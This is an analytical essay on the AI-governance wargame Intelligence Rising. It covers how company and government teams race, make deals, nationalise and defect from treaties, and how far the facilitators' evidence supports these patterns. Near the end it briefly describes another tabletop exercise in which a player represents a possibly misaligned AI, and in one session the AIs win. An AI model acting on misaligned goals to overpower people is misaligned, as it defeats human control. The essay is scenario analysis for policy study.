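Chinese companies' loyalty may mean only that the two Chinese teams have stopped behaving like separate organisations, so the difference in deception doesn't necessarily mean that players portray these companies as more honest. They still deceive outsiders, as in the facilitators' example of Tencent's secret project to build and deploy RTAI.

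### The bargain over autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are a common source of tension between the US government and US companies, according to cluster #10. The weapons are a capability on the technology tree, so players have to assign researchers to develop them. The US government players approach a company because it has much more research capacity than they do.

The request usually starts an argument within the company team. The facilitators don't record what the players say, but the work would take researchers away from the race, and some players may object to building weapons at all. But refusing could annoy a government that writes the regulations and controls the military that would defend the company.

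The company sometimes refuses to develop the weapons for the government, but in quite a few games it agrees in exchange for resources. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that US companies often contest this kind of work and then, many times, do it secretly as part of a deal with the US government. In these cases, the company hides the work from the public and other teams, but not from its own government.

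An invented example shows when such a deal is worth taking. Alphabet has seven researchers, rolls one die for each, and needs two rolls of 5 or 6 to reach each new level of research. The US government asks it to put two researchers on weapons for one turn, and in return offers two extra researchers from the next turn onwards.

| | First turn | Each later turn |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet refuses | 7 dice, 74% chance of a new level | 7 dice, 74% |
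| Alphabet accepts | 5 dice, 54% | 9 dice, 86% |

By accepting the deal, Alphabet would on average gain slightly fewer levels over two turns than by refusing (1.40 against 1.47), but slightly more over three (2.25 against 2.21), and the advantage would keep growing. The deal is therefore attractive early in the game, but a company that expects the game to end within two turns does better to refuse, even if its players have no moral objection to weapons. A government that wants the weapons late in the game would have to offer more.

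A deal about weapons can also speed up the race to RTAI. In the example, Alphabet gets more researchers and can put all of them back on basic research once the weapons are finished.

Secrecy may make the weapons more dangerous to the world. The facilitators found that building up hard power can be less destabilising than building up cyber power, and suggest this could be because teams inevitably build hard power in public. A secret weapons programme removes that advantage, because China can't respond to it or negotiate over it until it finds out.

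### Partnership or nationalisation

Governments often try to take over companies or partner with them towards the endgame. According to cluster #7a, complete nationalisation, as opposed to partnership, is acceptable in China but not in the West, which often works to China's advantage.

One advantage of taking over a company is its cyber power. In the facilitators' example, China nationalises Baidu and gains enough cyber power for a decisive lead. Suppose China has 5 points of cyber power, Baidu has 2 and no other team has more than 4. If the facilitator adds Baidu's points to China's, China has 7, which gives it the 3-point lead needed to win under Intelligence Rising's rules. The other teams then have one turn to close the gap, or China wins without building RTAI. Games don't often end this way, but the possibility gives a government a reason to take over even a company that is losing the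 research race.

A US government that tries to fully nationalise a company faces extra checks. The facilitator may ask for an internal stability check to represent opposition in Congress, or an opposed soft power check to represent the company's legal challenges. Full nationalisation is therefore rare in the United States partly because of how facilitators rule on it.

The soft power check probably gets harder for the government as the game goes on. Suppose each side rolls one die per point of soft power, a 5 or 6 counts as a success, and the government needs more successes than the company. With three points each, the government wins 33% of the time. If the company has grown to five points and the government still has three, the government's chance falls to 19%. A US government would do better to try early, but it has little reason to take such a drastic step then.

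The US players can also use the Defense Production Act, which the facilitators say effectively lets federal agencies take control of a firm's operations when those operations are critical to national security. Players very rarely use it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this is because companies have so much soft and economic power by the later stages of the game, which is consistent with the falling odds in the example.

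In the United States, the company and the government usually form a partnership, and the company often keeps the final decision on whether to deploy RTAI. The government keeps its hard power and can use it to defend the company. This arrangement strongly favors the company, because if it deploys RTAI and China responds with force, the US government has to deal with an attack that the company's decision provoked.

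It is harder to say whether the arrangement makes deployment less safe. Company teams tend to be less careful than governments, but no team of either kind delayed deployment over safety, so there is little evidence that a US government with the final say would have waited. It might still have made deployment safer by insisting on more safety research before the system was ready.

The facilitators think China is generally more successful at working towards safe RTAI internally, largely because it can nationalise its companies so easily. They also consider nationalisation, especially when combined with international agreements, the most effective solution to the coordination problem. Central control would make it just as easy to carry out a decision to neglect safety as one to prioritise it, so China's results also depend on its government players, who tend to care about safety.

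### States racing through companies

In most games, governments race each other through companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider this natural in the United States because the government tends to focus on competition with China, while the labs focus on building AI quickly. Both want speed, so an alliance can easily form without either changing its priorities.

States compete directly in a large minority of games, and these games often involve nationalisation. The facilitators use that word more broadly here than in cluster #7a, to include partnerships. They also list partnerships as a way for states to race through companies, so a game in which the US government and Microsoft build RTAI together could fit either description. A race through companies can also become a direct one when a government takes over its company. The frequencies of the two kinds of race are therefore best read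 as a rough indication of how deeply governments get involved, not as a division of the 43 games into separate groups.

Government backing could make the game's ending safer in one respect. If two companies merge their projects under a national partnership, one fewer system has to pass the safety check. There is no such benefit if the companies take the government's money but keep building separate systems.

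Government backing also raises the stakes for the other side. When the United States backs Alphabet, a lead for the company becomes a lead for the country, and the Chinese players have to consider what a rival state would do with RTAI.

### Attacks by the bloc that is behind

In quite a few games, the team in second place attacks the leader to stop it from reaching RTAI. The facilitators call this pattern "bad losers" (cluster #4). The attacker is usually a government allied with a company, either China with Tencent or the United States with Alphabet or Microsoft.

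In one example, China and Tencent learn from public research or spying that Alphabet is pursuing RTAI. They launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project, or to position themselves to steal the technology if Alphabet succeeds. Other conflicts in the endgame involve troops or autonomous weapons, and a few games have included nuclear weapons.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military conflict never improves the endgame. It can destroy data centres, reduce the number of researchers and wipe out safety research, and it gives everyone a strong incentive to deploy before the situation gets worse.

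A team can still have a selfish reason to attack. Suppose Alphabet is about to deploy a system with an 80% chance of being safe, and the Chinese bloc can't catch up in time. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping Alphabet, and if it succeeds, the two blocs are equally likely to deploy a system first. The conflict also means that whichever system is eventually deployed has only a 60% chance of being safe.

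| | China's bloc wins safely | US bloc wins safely | Everyone loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's bloc does nothing | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| China's bloc attacks | 15% | 45% | 40% |

The attack doubles the risk of catastrophe, but it gives the Chinese bloc its only chance of winning. It makes sense for players who value a safe US victory less than about 43% as much as their own (15 divided by 35).

Players who fear domination may well value it at less than that. The facilitators say the second-place team will probably feel justified in attacking, because a rival's RTAI could threaten its state's existence or lock in the rival's values permanently. An agreement guaranteeing each state's autonomy would make losing the race less frightening, and so make an attack less attractive.

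Safety work by the leader doesn't remove the fear of a rival that expects to be dominated, because that rival has more to fear from a system that works as the leader intends than from an accident. Safety work may reassure a rival that is worried about an accident, and some attacks do follow a leader's neglect of safety. But the facilitators have frequently seen strong safety efforts fail in the endgame because a state that was behind started a conflict. A company can therefore do everything right on safety and still lose its project to an attack, especially if its government hasn't assured the other side about what will happen after deployment.

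## Coordination between companies and how it fails

Company teams in Intelligence Rising cooperate with rivals mostly on matters that don't decide who reaches RTAI first. They sometimes coordinate safety research, and joint organisations tend to appear around the middle of a game. Agreements to slow down or to develop RTAI together came up in only a few of the 43 games, and usually at least one party broke them.

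### What companies agree on

Safety research is an easy place for companies to start cooperating, because every team loses if any deployed system is unsafe. Suppose two safety technologies are still missing, each needs one roll of 5 or 6, and Alphabet and Microsoft can each spare two researchers. A company that works alone and rolls one die for each technology has an 11% chance of completing both. If the companies share their results, each technology gets two dice, and each company's chance rises to 31%. The chance is the same whether each company takes one technology or both companies work on both.

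An industry body, such as the US companies' safety collaboration, may ease the rivalry between Alphabet and Microsoft, but it leaves out Tencent, whose progress may worry them more. Wider arrangements are possible, as Avin and colleagues list cross-industry agreements and safety collaborations among the topics that came up at least once in the early free-form games.

Pooling cyber defences is a smaller sacrifice for a company, since it uses a policy action but doesn't require anyone to slow down. Supporting a treaty between states can also be a small sacrifice at first. In the facilitators' example, the United States and China lead the treaty and the companies back it. The sacrifice becomes larger when the treaty requires the leading company to stop and give up an advantage it has spent the whole game building.

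| Form of coordination | What a company gives up | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated safety research | Some researchers | Sometimes |
| Industry body, or joint body with a government | Usually a policy action | Tends to appear mid-game |
| Pooled cyber defence | A policy action | No frequency reported |
| Support for a treaty between states | Little, until the treaty requires restraint | No separate frequency reported |
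| Slowing down or jointly developing RTAI | Speed, and perhaps the lead | A few games |

The abstract of the facilitator study lists the emergence of international agreements as a key recurring theme, which seems hard to reconcile with "few games". Part of the explanation may be that teams negotiate much more often than they agree. Races often lead to talks between the United States and China in the endgame, especially when players portray the two countries' leaders realistically. Under time pressure, the two sides usually fail to find terms that satisfy both. When they do hurriedly draft an agreement, defections often follow, and the game ends in cyber attacks or military conflict.

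### How the defection check works

Teams that sign a treaty promise to limit what they do, but they can still keep their research secret. The facilitator uses a defection check to find out which teams intend to keep that promise.

After the teams agree on a treaty, the facilitator considers how much effort they have put into verification, meaning ways to check that everyone complies, and indicates how easy it would be to cheat. The facilitator then asks each party in secret whether it will comply or attempt to defect, so each decides without knowing the others' answers. Presumably an attempted defection can fail, and more verification makes failure more likely.

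A hypothetical example shows how much verification a treaty might need. Suppose Alphabet cares only about winning, and its chance of winning safely is 40% if it complies, 60% if it cheats undetected, and 10% if the other parties catch it cheating. Alphabet then does better by cheating as long as the chance of getting caught is below 40%. Now suppose each policy action used for verification gives the inspectors one die, and a 5 or 6 exposes the cheating. One action gives them a 33% chance of catching Alphabet, which is slightly too low to deter it, so they need two actions, which raise the chance to 56%.

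Spending two actions on verification would use up a team's whole turn, or half a turn each for two teams that shared the work. This makes verification particularly hard to arrange in the endgame, when teams have the most other uses for their actions.

Cheating, by contrast, may not use any actions. In the facilitators' example of a secretly broken treaty, Microsoft only has to keep its researchers where they are and hide the allocation. Its rivals see no new breakthrough in the world update, just as they would if Microsoft were complying. They may not learn the truth until Microsoft is ready to deploy.

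The treaty lasts only until the safety research is finished, so Microsoft could also resume honestly by helping to finish it. A ban with a clear end point may be easier to keep than an open-ended one, if the parties can agree on when the research is complete.

### What one defection shows

In the few games with an agreement to slow down or jointly develop RTAI, at least one team with significant research capacity usually defected. This is weak evidence about how trustworthy any one player is, because an agreement with several parties gives several teams a chance to break it, and a single defection is enough for the game to count.

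The table shows how often someone would defect if each party decided independently. The compliance rates are illustrative.

| Chance that each party complies | Two parties | Three parties | Four parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 27% | 34% |
| 80% | 36% | 49% | 59% |
| 70% | 51% | 66% | 76% |

If four teams each comply 80% of the time, at least one defects in 59% of games. An observer could therefore accurately report "usually at least one defection" even though each team usually kept its word.

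The small number of games adds to the uncertainty. Suppose there were five games with such a treaty, each with four parties, and each party complied 90% of the time. There would still be a 23% chance of a defection in at least three of the five games.

However, players' decisions may not be independent. A friendly session could leave everyone inclined to comply, and a hostile one could make everyone suspicious. At the extreme, if all four parties always made the same choice, an 80% compliance rate would produce a defection in only 20% of games. A defection in most games would then mean that teams broke their promises more often than they kept them. The number of defectors in each game would help distinguish these possibilities, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report it.

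The defectors' research capacity doesn't show that strong teams are less honest. A team with hardly any researchers gains little by cheating on a research treaty, so the real temptation falls on teams with more research capacity. Many of these are presumably companies, since companies usually lead in research, but the cluster doesn't include that information, and a government that has taken over a company would face the same temptation.

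A single defection can be enough to break a treaty. If three teams stop and the fourth carries on, the treaty helps the fourth by holding back its competitors. The facilitators have seen deception break agreements and cause steep drops in global stability, followed by cyber or military conflict. Stability may already be low by then. In an example elsewhere in the study, it starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

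### What helps agreements hold

Avin and colleagues found in 2020 that agreements on safety and on destabilising uses of AI are easier to reach when players are already inclined to cooperate, when they start early and keep expanding the cooperation, or when they recognise a common threat. The threat could be a dangerous technology close to completion or a past major accident. Players can then sometimes forgive earlier spying, sabotage, poaching or tariffs because they need each other's help.

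Root (2026) reaches a similar idea through game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In an extension of his model of a geopolitical race towards AGI, existential and systemic risks accumulate from sources such as misuse or misalignment. These shared risks could create conditions for cooperation to stop the technology from spreading. The model supports the logic of the common-threat condition, but it can't be used to estimate how often players would recognise such a threat in time.

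Timing makes coordination difficult. In the first turns, teams have time to build trust, but RTAI still looks far away. By the time an unsafe system is nearly finished, the threat is obvious, but only a turn or two remains. The failed endgame talks fit this pattern. An accident halfway through the game might help more than an early start or a late threat, since it would give players a reason to cooperate while they still had time to work out the details.

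Early agreements can also break down later in the game. The facilitators sometimes saw teams take strong action on AI safety early on and then turn to other goals. A treaty signed in the first turn of a six-turn game also faces two US elections before the last turn, and the facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupts trust and agreements with other states. A treaty can therefore collapse because new leaders no longer want it, even if no one has cheated.

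In the later study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues put more weight on verification and states. They think the best chances come from recognising the scale of the problem early, building trust over years, and eventually signing treaties with rigorous checks on both states and companies. They also call effective coordination between states crucial in games that go well. This can include sharing research findings, working together on safety or creating universal regulation. Outside the game, Gruetzemacher told Axios that the US administration should realise "there has to be some sort of coordination or cooperation on algorithmic development".

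Some promises are much harder to verify than a halt in research. The facilitators imagine that China has agreed to let Western states build their own RTAI if China builds it first, and ask what would stop China from breaking the agreement afterwards. They answer that developers would have to build technical safeguards into the systems, and other parties would have to oversee development to confirm that the safeguards were there. This would require unprecedented cooperation on some of the most sensitive national security technology. The game can't test such a promise very well, because play typically ends soon after RTAI arrives, before anyone has to honour it.

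Even a treaty that everyone keeps doesn't guarantee a good ending. The facilitators usually still roll dice to decide the outcome, because the parties may have failed to solve the technical problem of making RTAI safe.

### Why the later account is less hopeful

Both analyses conclude that cooperation matters, but the later one is more pessimistic about achieving it. In 2020, Avin and colleagues called cooperation "robustly beneficial, and often necessary" for a good outcome for all players, and reported that various coalitions "can prove stable". The later study's title for cluster #7 describes cooperation as hard and "usually only achieved through top down intervention", such as a public-private partnership or nationalisation.

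These statements are consistent, because some coalitions can last even if most ambitious treaties fail. A coalition between Alphabet and the US government needs much less restraint than a treaty between all the companies in a race. The early paper also drew on so few structured games that it could support firmer claims about what was possible than about what was usual.

The games changed too. Some earlier games had alliances between the heads of rival AI labs, but none of the twelve clusters in the later study mentions one. Later players also knew more about AI risk, which the facilitators say tended to focus games on the harder parts of racing and coordination. Better-informed players might have attempted harder agreements, and failed more often, without being any less cooperative.

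The effect of the new rules on coordination is harder to judge. The formal conditions for winning may have made players more competitive, but the shared conditions for losing should have made the common threat clearer. The defection check may have led to more defections by giving the idea of cheating to players who wouldn't have thought of it. But offering players an option doesn't always lead them to take it, since no team accepted the explicit offer to delay deployment.

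The two papers also had different aims. The first presented a new method and its early results, including when agreements were easier to reach. The second looked for recurring storylines and lessons for policymakers, and by then its facilitators had become much more worried about where a race could lead. This could have made failed agreements more prominent in the second paper, even if they had not become more common.

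The title of cluster #7 also goes somewhat further than the evidence listed under it. The example of a broken treaty involves one led by the US and Chinese governments, so it doesn't show that companies fail to coordinate without government involvement. It suggests that government leadership isn't enough while each team still decides for itself whether to comply. A partnership or takeover can merge some of those decisions. If the US government and Alphabet decide as one, and China and Tencent do the same, a treaty has two parties instead of four. If each party has an 80% chance of complying in either case, the chance that at least one defects falls from 59% to 36%.

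## How the patterns were recorded and how consistent they are

Almost everything known about how company teams race, put off safety work, ally with governments and coordinate comes from three facilitators who looked back in 2024 on games they had run since 2020. They had notes on some games and relied on memory for the rest. Their study is good evidence that the patterns recur but weaker evidence of how often, because the only count it gives for any of them is that no deployments were delayed.

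### From game notes to clusters

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after every game, and according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, they did so for 17 of the 43 games. The form covered the date, the type of group, any changes to the format, and the main events from the early turns to the endgame. Facilitators also ranked the presence of eleven themes, including agreements between states or companies, competition for research talent, espionage, and military threats. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client on similar topics.

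Between about 15 and 26 of the 43 games had no written record, depending on how many had both a form and a report. The journal received the paper in September 2024, two months after the last game. About half of the games had taken place more than two years before that, in July 2022 or earlier.

Saeri, the study's fourth author, led the next stage. He and the facilitators agreed on three questions, one of which, about recurring behaviour, produced the twelve clusters. He then gave each facilitator the forms from their own games, and each wrote a separate list of answers. In a final session, the facilitators sorted all the answers into clusters, using virtual sticky notes on an online whiteboard. They named the clusters together and added observations as they talked.

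Writing separate lists was sensible because it kept the facilitators from simply agreeing with whoever spoke first. But the study doesn't include the lists, so readers can't tell whether all three facilitators separately wrote that companies race when research is public, or whether one wrote it and the others agreed later. Three separate mentions would be considerably stronger evidence, but the facilitators had been swapping lessons from their games for years and acknowledge that their reflections are not independent.

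The question about recurring behaviour also made exceptions easy to leave out. A facilitator who remembered eight games with a race and four without one could honestly list racing as a recurring storyline without mentioning the four exceptions. The rankings of the eleven themes could have helped, since they apply to individual games, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no frequencies for them. Figures from 17 games would have been rough anyway, and those games may not have been typical if facilitators were more likely to write up eventful ones.

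The game's purpose helps explain the thin records. CSER presents it as a training workshop, and the facilitators say they designed it mainly for teaching. Full-scale wargames, which can last for days, often have dedicated note-takers, but in Intelligence Rising one person may have to explain the rules, answer private messages, resolve every team's moves, narrate the results and remember it all afterwards.

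The facilitators found it harder to keep track of the overall story online, where players talked in parallel video chats and sent private messages. In-person games resumed only in 2022, so the 13 games from 2020 and 2021 were presumably online, as were five later ones that the study lists as remote. In at least these 18 games, two companies could have made a deal that the facilitator never heard about. The study may therefore understate how often companies coordinated, especially when a deal produced no result.

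### Who ran the games, and for whom

An appendix to the facilitator study lists all 43 games with their dates, facilitators and clients. Thirty-three games had one facilitator, nine had two, and one game, for an AI company in May 2023, had all three. Avin facilitated 20 games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15.

No facilitator saw even half of the games. The study's claims about what happened in most games therefore combine three partial views, and the facilitators would have had to trust each other's memories of the games they had missed. For the ten shared games, two people could have tested their memories by describing the same game separately and comparing their accounts, but the study includes no such comparison.

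The clients were quite varied, as a count from the appendix shows.

| Type of group | Games | Paid games |
|---|---|---|
| University course | 7 | 7 |
| Think tank or NGO | 7 | 4 |
| Student group | 6 | 3 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 | 4 |
| Conference | 5 | 1 |
| AI company | 4 | 2 |
| Academic group | 3 | 0 |
| Insurance company | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 22 |

The main text of the study miscounts the 38 games that were not at conferences as 22 paid and 17 unpaid, which adds up to 39. The appendix shows that one of the 22 paid games was at a conference in the United States in March 2023, so the correct figures are 21 paid and 17 unpaid. The error does not affect the patterns, and the totals for facilitators, client types and locations all match the appendix.

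The study doesn't report separate results for the four games run for AI companies, which would be especially interesting because the players knew the industry from the inside. Still, four games would be too few to show much, and only some of the players would have played a company, since employees would have filled all the teams, including the governments.

The study also combines 27 games played before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with 16 played afterwards, according to the appendix. The clusters don't show whether any pattern grew stronger or weaker over the four years. If company teams raced in nearly all the early games and somewhat fewer of the later ones, for example, the overall description could still be "almost always".

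### What the frequency words support

Gruetzemacher and colleagues use undefined words such as "almost always", "often" and "few" to describe how common the patterns are. If "often" means 30% to 70% of games, it could refer to anywhere from 13 to 30 games. The table lists their wording for each of the main company patterns, with a judgement of how well that wording supports a claim that the pattern is regular.

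| Behaviour | Wording | Games it refers to | Support for a regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race each other | "almost always" | Those with all research public | Strong, but only for those games |
| Companies recruit or poach researchers | "often" | Not stated | Moderate |
| Companies cut corners on safety in the endgame | "frequently" | Not stated | Moderate |
| US companies side with Western governments | "typically" | Apparently all | Fairly strong |
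| Governments try to take over companies or partner with them | "often" | Those that reach the late stages | Moderate |
| US companies develop autonomous weapons in return for resources | "quite a few games" | All | Weak |
| Teams agree to slow down or develop RTAI jointly | "few games" | All | Strong evidence that it is unusual |
| At least one party to such an agreement defects | "usually" | Only those few | Weak |

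The claim about racing has the strongest wording, but its meaning depends on what the facilitators counted as a race. Almost any game would qualify if two companies only had to be pursuing advanced AI at the same time. A stricter definition might require one company to move researchers to a project because its rival was catching up. Fewer races would probably meet that definition, but they would be more informative about how players respond to competition. The examples in the cluster, such as companies competing to be first to promising advances, suggest something closer to the stricter definition.

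The alliance between China and its company may be one of the better-supported patterns, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues say only that Chinese companies are "typically" inclined to support the state when asked. The facilitators could see the two teams sitting at the same table and planning together, which takes little interpretation and is easy to remember. Putting off safety work is harder to judge, because a facilitator who sees that a company has assigned nobody to safety in a turn still has to decide whether it is cutting corners or sensibly waiting until the work is more useful.

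In the facilitators' earlier paper, Avin and colleagues had already seen players put everything they could into more advanced technology under the 2019 rules. This is some evidence that the pattern was consistent over time and survived a change of rules. But the same three people wrote that paper and ran the later games, so its agreement with the facilitator study does not suggest that a different observer would have seen the pattern too.

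### How much the zero can show

The finding that no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns is easier to test because it is a count. Suppose the deploying team in each game has the same chance, p, of such a delay, and that the games are independent. The chance of seeing no such delays in 43 games is then (1 − p)^43. This is 11% if p is 5%, 5% if p is about 7%, and 1% if p is 10%.

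This 7% figure is a 95% upper bound. If the real rate were any higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no delays in 43 games. The result is therefore consistent with teams never delaying, but also with teams delaying in about one game in fifteen.

Some of the 43 games may not have tested whether a team would delay. The facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost all games. A few games ended before anyone reached RTAI because one team had already gained a decisive advantage. In others, the team may have done so much safety work that it had no serious concerns left. If fewer games gave teams a real opportunity to delay, the bound is higher.

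| Independent opportunities to delay | 95% upper bound on the rate of delay |
|---|---|
| 43, the total number of games | 7% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 17, the number of games with a form | 16% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 4, the number of games for AI companies | 53% |

Even the bound for ten opportunities would be a substantial result, since it would mean that teams with safety concerns went ahead at least about three quarters of the time. With only four opportunities, the games for AI companies could reveal little on their own, because people who work at such companies might delay half the time and still, by chance, not delay in any of the four games.

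These calculations assume that the games are independent, but only three people ran them. One facilitator might present waiting as a responsible choice, while another might mention that a rival could deploy first. If the second wording discouraged players from waiting, it would do so across that facilitator's games, and the repeated refusals to wait would partly reflect the wording.

A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the 43 games were split evenly between the facilitators, each game would share its facilitator with about 13.3 others. With a fairly weak correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes of any two games that share a facilitator, the 43 games would contain about as much information as 18 independent ones (43 / (1 + 13.3 × 0.1)), and the bound would rise from 7% to about 15%. If each facilitator's games always turned out the same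 way, there would in effect be only three independent games, and the bound would be 63%.

Incomplete records also weaken the result. If the facilitators would have remembered every delay in the 17 games with forms but only half of those in the other 26, the upper bound would be about 10%. This is probably too pessimistic, because a team that stopped when it was about to win would have been a striking exception, which the facilitators would be more likely to remember than an ordinary race. A more serious problem is that they might remember the event but not count it as a delay.

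The same method shows how useful the unpublished form data could be. If the forms had recorded a race in 16 of 17 games, for instance, the underlying rate would be at least 75% at the same confidence level. That would still leave some doubt about whether the other 26 games were similar, but it would be much more informative than "almost always".

### One game from the players' side

The facilitator's summary and several players' own accounts are public for one online game. The players wrote in early March 2021 about a game they had played the previous Saturday, which matches the appendix entry for 27 February, when Gruetzemacher ran a remote game for a training course. The game is therefore almost certainly one of the 43, so readers can check the clusters against what players remembered within days of playing.

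Much of it fits the reported patterns. Alphabet first used its researchers to unlock new products and capabilities, and spent money to attract more talent. The Chinese player, who had played before, contacted Tencent early and found it quite willing to work together.

Alphabet fits the pattern less well because it began safety work well before the last minute. Under pressure from the United States and China, it turned to safety research in the middle of the game and advertised itself as a responsible company, partly to attract researchers. The motive may have been commercial. Its player later believed that Alphabet had done more safety research than anyone else.

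The teams also reached one of the rare agreements to slow down. Under it, the US government would police Alphabet, the Chinese government would police Tencent, and safety research would be public. The two companies used their soft power together to press other technology firms to stop advancing AI capabilities. Those firms, which the facilitator controlled, carried on anyway, so Alphabet's player began to worry that one of them would reach transformative AI first.

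Then China came close to winning through cyber power. The US players wanted Alphabet to develop a cyber weapon that could prevent this, and agreed to overlook its breach of the agreement. Alphabet instead pursued a technology leading to AGI. Its player reasoned that if somebody was going to build such a system, it should be the company with the most talent and safety research.

The facilitator's summary describes this as Alphabet breaking the agreement unilaterally. According to the players, the US government, which had championed the agreement, also helped to break it, although it had consented only to a different project. In the facilitator study's terms, the game would count as having at least one defection by a team with significant research capacity, which would be accurate but would omit the US government's part.

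Alphabet's player also regretted doing the research openly. The player had wanted to keep it secret but hadn't fully understood how secret actions worked, so the company's apparent open defiance of a treaty was partly a beginner's mistake.

China responded with cyber attacks and a military strike on Alphabet's headquarters. These left the company with only one unit of talent for its attempt at AGI, and the attempt failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but the China-led coalition still gained a decisive advantage through cyber power. Its leader then chose to develop CAIS and spend years validating the safety procedures before full deployment. The system turned out to be safe, an outcome determined by rolling a ten-sided die.

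This ending is hard to reconcile with the finding that no team delayed deployment. The facilitators may have had a good reason not to count it as a delay, since China had already defeated its rivals and could wait without risking a loss. The years of validation may also have been part of the closing story rather than a response to an imminent concern. But another observer could reasonably have counted it. One delay in 43 games would raise the upper bound from 7% to about 11%, and readers can't tell from the study whether other games ended similarly.

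This is only one game, and probably not a typical one. The facilitator called it the most interesting and entertaining he had run since Intelligence Rising went online, which may help explain why people wrote about it. It is most useful as an example of how much a short entry in a list of recurring behaviours can leave out.

### Evidence from other observers

The team has promised a larger study of players, which would help. The preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues attributes it to Mani and colleagues, while the journal version mentions surveys and interviews to be published "in due course". The study doesn't appear to have come out yet. It mainly covers how the game influences players, so it may not count what company teams do. Interviews could still reveal why players made certain choices, such as whether a company skipped safety research because of its rivals or because its players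 forgot about it.

Games outside the 43 could also provide a check. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay counted about 50 games by April 2024, and 41 of the 43 had taken place by then. That leaves roughly nine others, some of which the study may have excluded because they used the policy tree. No figures on company behaviour in these games seem to be public. The later Paris game that TIME described fits the pattern of neglecting safety, but a single game can't show how common the pattern is.

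New facilitators have joined the team since 2023, and the original three, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, hope to publish lessons from them too. If people who didn't design the game reported similar behaviour, the patterns would be less likely to depend on how the original three run it. It would help if the new facilitators recorded a few facts after every game, such as whether all research was public, how many researchers each company assigned to safety, and whether the deploying team considered waiting.

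The three facilitators would also like other teams to develop and run their own games so that they can compare lessons. Some already exist. For example, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran a three-hour game called Age of Intelligence in December 2024. Thirty students and staff took part, most of them in five teams representing major powers and technology companies. The game also had an environmental activist and an investigative journalist who could expose questionable deals. The journalist makes this game an interesting comparison, because a company that plans to break a promise in secret has to worry about publicity as well as its rivals' spies.

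A player of Intelligence Rising has also published a home-made version for 8 to 20 people. It has five rounds, each representing three years, and the organisers give each of the four groups secret goals, resources and weaknesses. If the organisers tell a company to aim to lead in AI, a race would be much less informative than one that players start without such instructions.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has a tabletop exercise in which one player represents the AI itself. This player randomly draws the AI's goals, which may be aligned with human interests, misaligned or a mixture. One participant has described two sessions. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participants expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China took this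 role but had much less leverage than the United States, and the AIs won easily.

The contrast suggests that the outcome of a pause may depend heavily on which government leads it, but two sessions are too few to establish this. The sessions are less informative about companies, because participants were meant to play the AI labs as they expected real labs to act. If the labs race, this may mainly show that participants already expected real labs to race. Counts of company behaviour don't appear to have been published for this exercise or the two Dutch games, so these games can't yet be used to check how often the facilitators' patterns occur.

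## How far the rules and the players produce the patterns

A pattern that recurs in every game can come from the rules, from the people who play and run the games, or from incentives that real AI developers share. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the facilitators ran all 43 games under much the same rules and mostly for people with similar interests.

Wargame designers have long known about this problem. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), a study of how professional military wargames fail, divides a wargame into ten elements, any of which can go wrong. Two of them are the rules and the participants, including the people who control the game.

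### A race in the design

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead unless governments act early on regulation or foresight. The facilitators report that companies outpace governments in most games, but this mainly confirms that the design works.

The rules also encourage companies to race each other. This race is separate from the one against governments, since a company can outrun a government without caring what its rivals do. Avin and colleagues explain that scarce AI talent in the 2019 version created an "adversarial tension", which they hoped would make players more creative.

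The rules also make technological progress the default. According to Intelligence Rising's introductory slides, each team must assign all its researchers every turn, and this doesn't use up a policy action, whereas passing a law does. A government therefore gets two policy actions every two years, while the technology advances whenever the dice rolls succeed. Players who want to stop the race have to find a way to do so and persuade the others. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, warn that wargames in general give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action.

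The designers deliberately made technological progress fast, partly to keep the political situation familiar, since few people could play a realistic US president in 2050 or 2100. Avin and colleagues also wanted a more dramatic game, and say they point out this bias in every debrief. The fast pace makes it harder for governments to keep up. If the leading company climbs one level of the technology tree per turn, it gets through half the tree while a government spends two turns agreeing on a law. However, the facilitators think their 2020 tree turned out to be a surprisingly reasonable model of AI progress up to 2024, so the pace may be less artificial than it first seemed.

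The victory conditions add to the rivalry. A team can win by leading by 3 points on one score, so every point a rival gains on that score can set the team back. Reaching RTAI safely is less exclusive, because two teams can do it in the same turn, but no condition rewards the teams for succeeding together.

In the 2021 game whose players published their accounts, a US player wanted to cooperate early on, but only out of personal preference, because nothing in the game rewarded it. The player also realised that someone who cared enough about humanity's survival would hardly mind which team won, but did not act on this because they wanted a fun, competitive game. The player suggested adding a victory condition that all teams could share.

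But players already put everything they could into advanced technology in 2019, before the game had victory conditions, so those conditions can't be the whole explanation.

### What a known last turn does

Players know roughly when a game will end. The slides list four to six rounds, and Axios reports that games usually last four to five hours, so players can also judge by the clock.

This matters because cooperation often depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose Alphabet and Tencent have agreed to slow down, and each keeps the agreement only because the other would retaliate if it cheated. On the sixth turn, neither has time left to retaliate, so both cheat. On the fifth turn, both know the agreement will collapse on the sixth whatever they do, so they gain nothing by keeping it and cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. Game theorists call this backward induction.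 It works even if the players don't know exactly when the game will end, as long as they know the latest turn on which it could.

Few players are likely to think this far ahead in the first turn. More plausibly, they care less about retaliation as fewer turns remain. The table compares a game assumed to be equally likely to last four, five or six turns with one that has a hidden end and a 20% chance of stopping after every turn.

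| Just after turn | Expected turns left in a game of 4–6 turns | Expected turns left with a hidden end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
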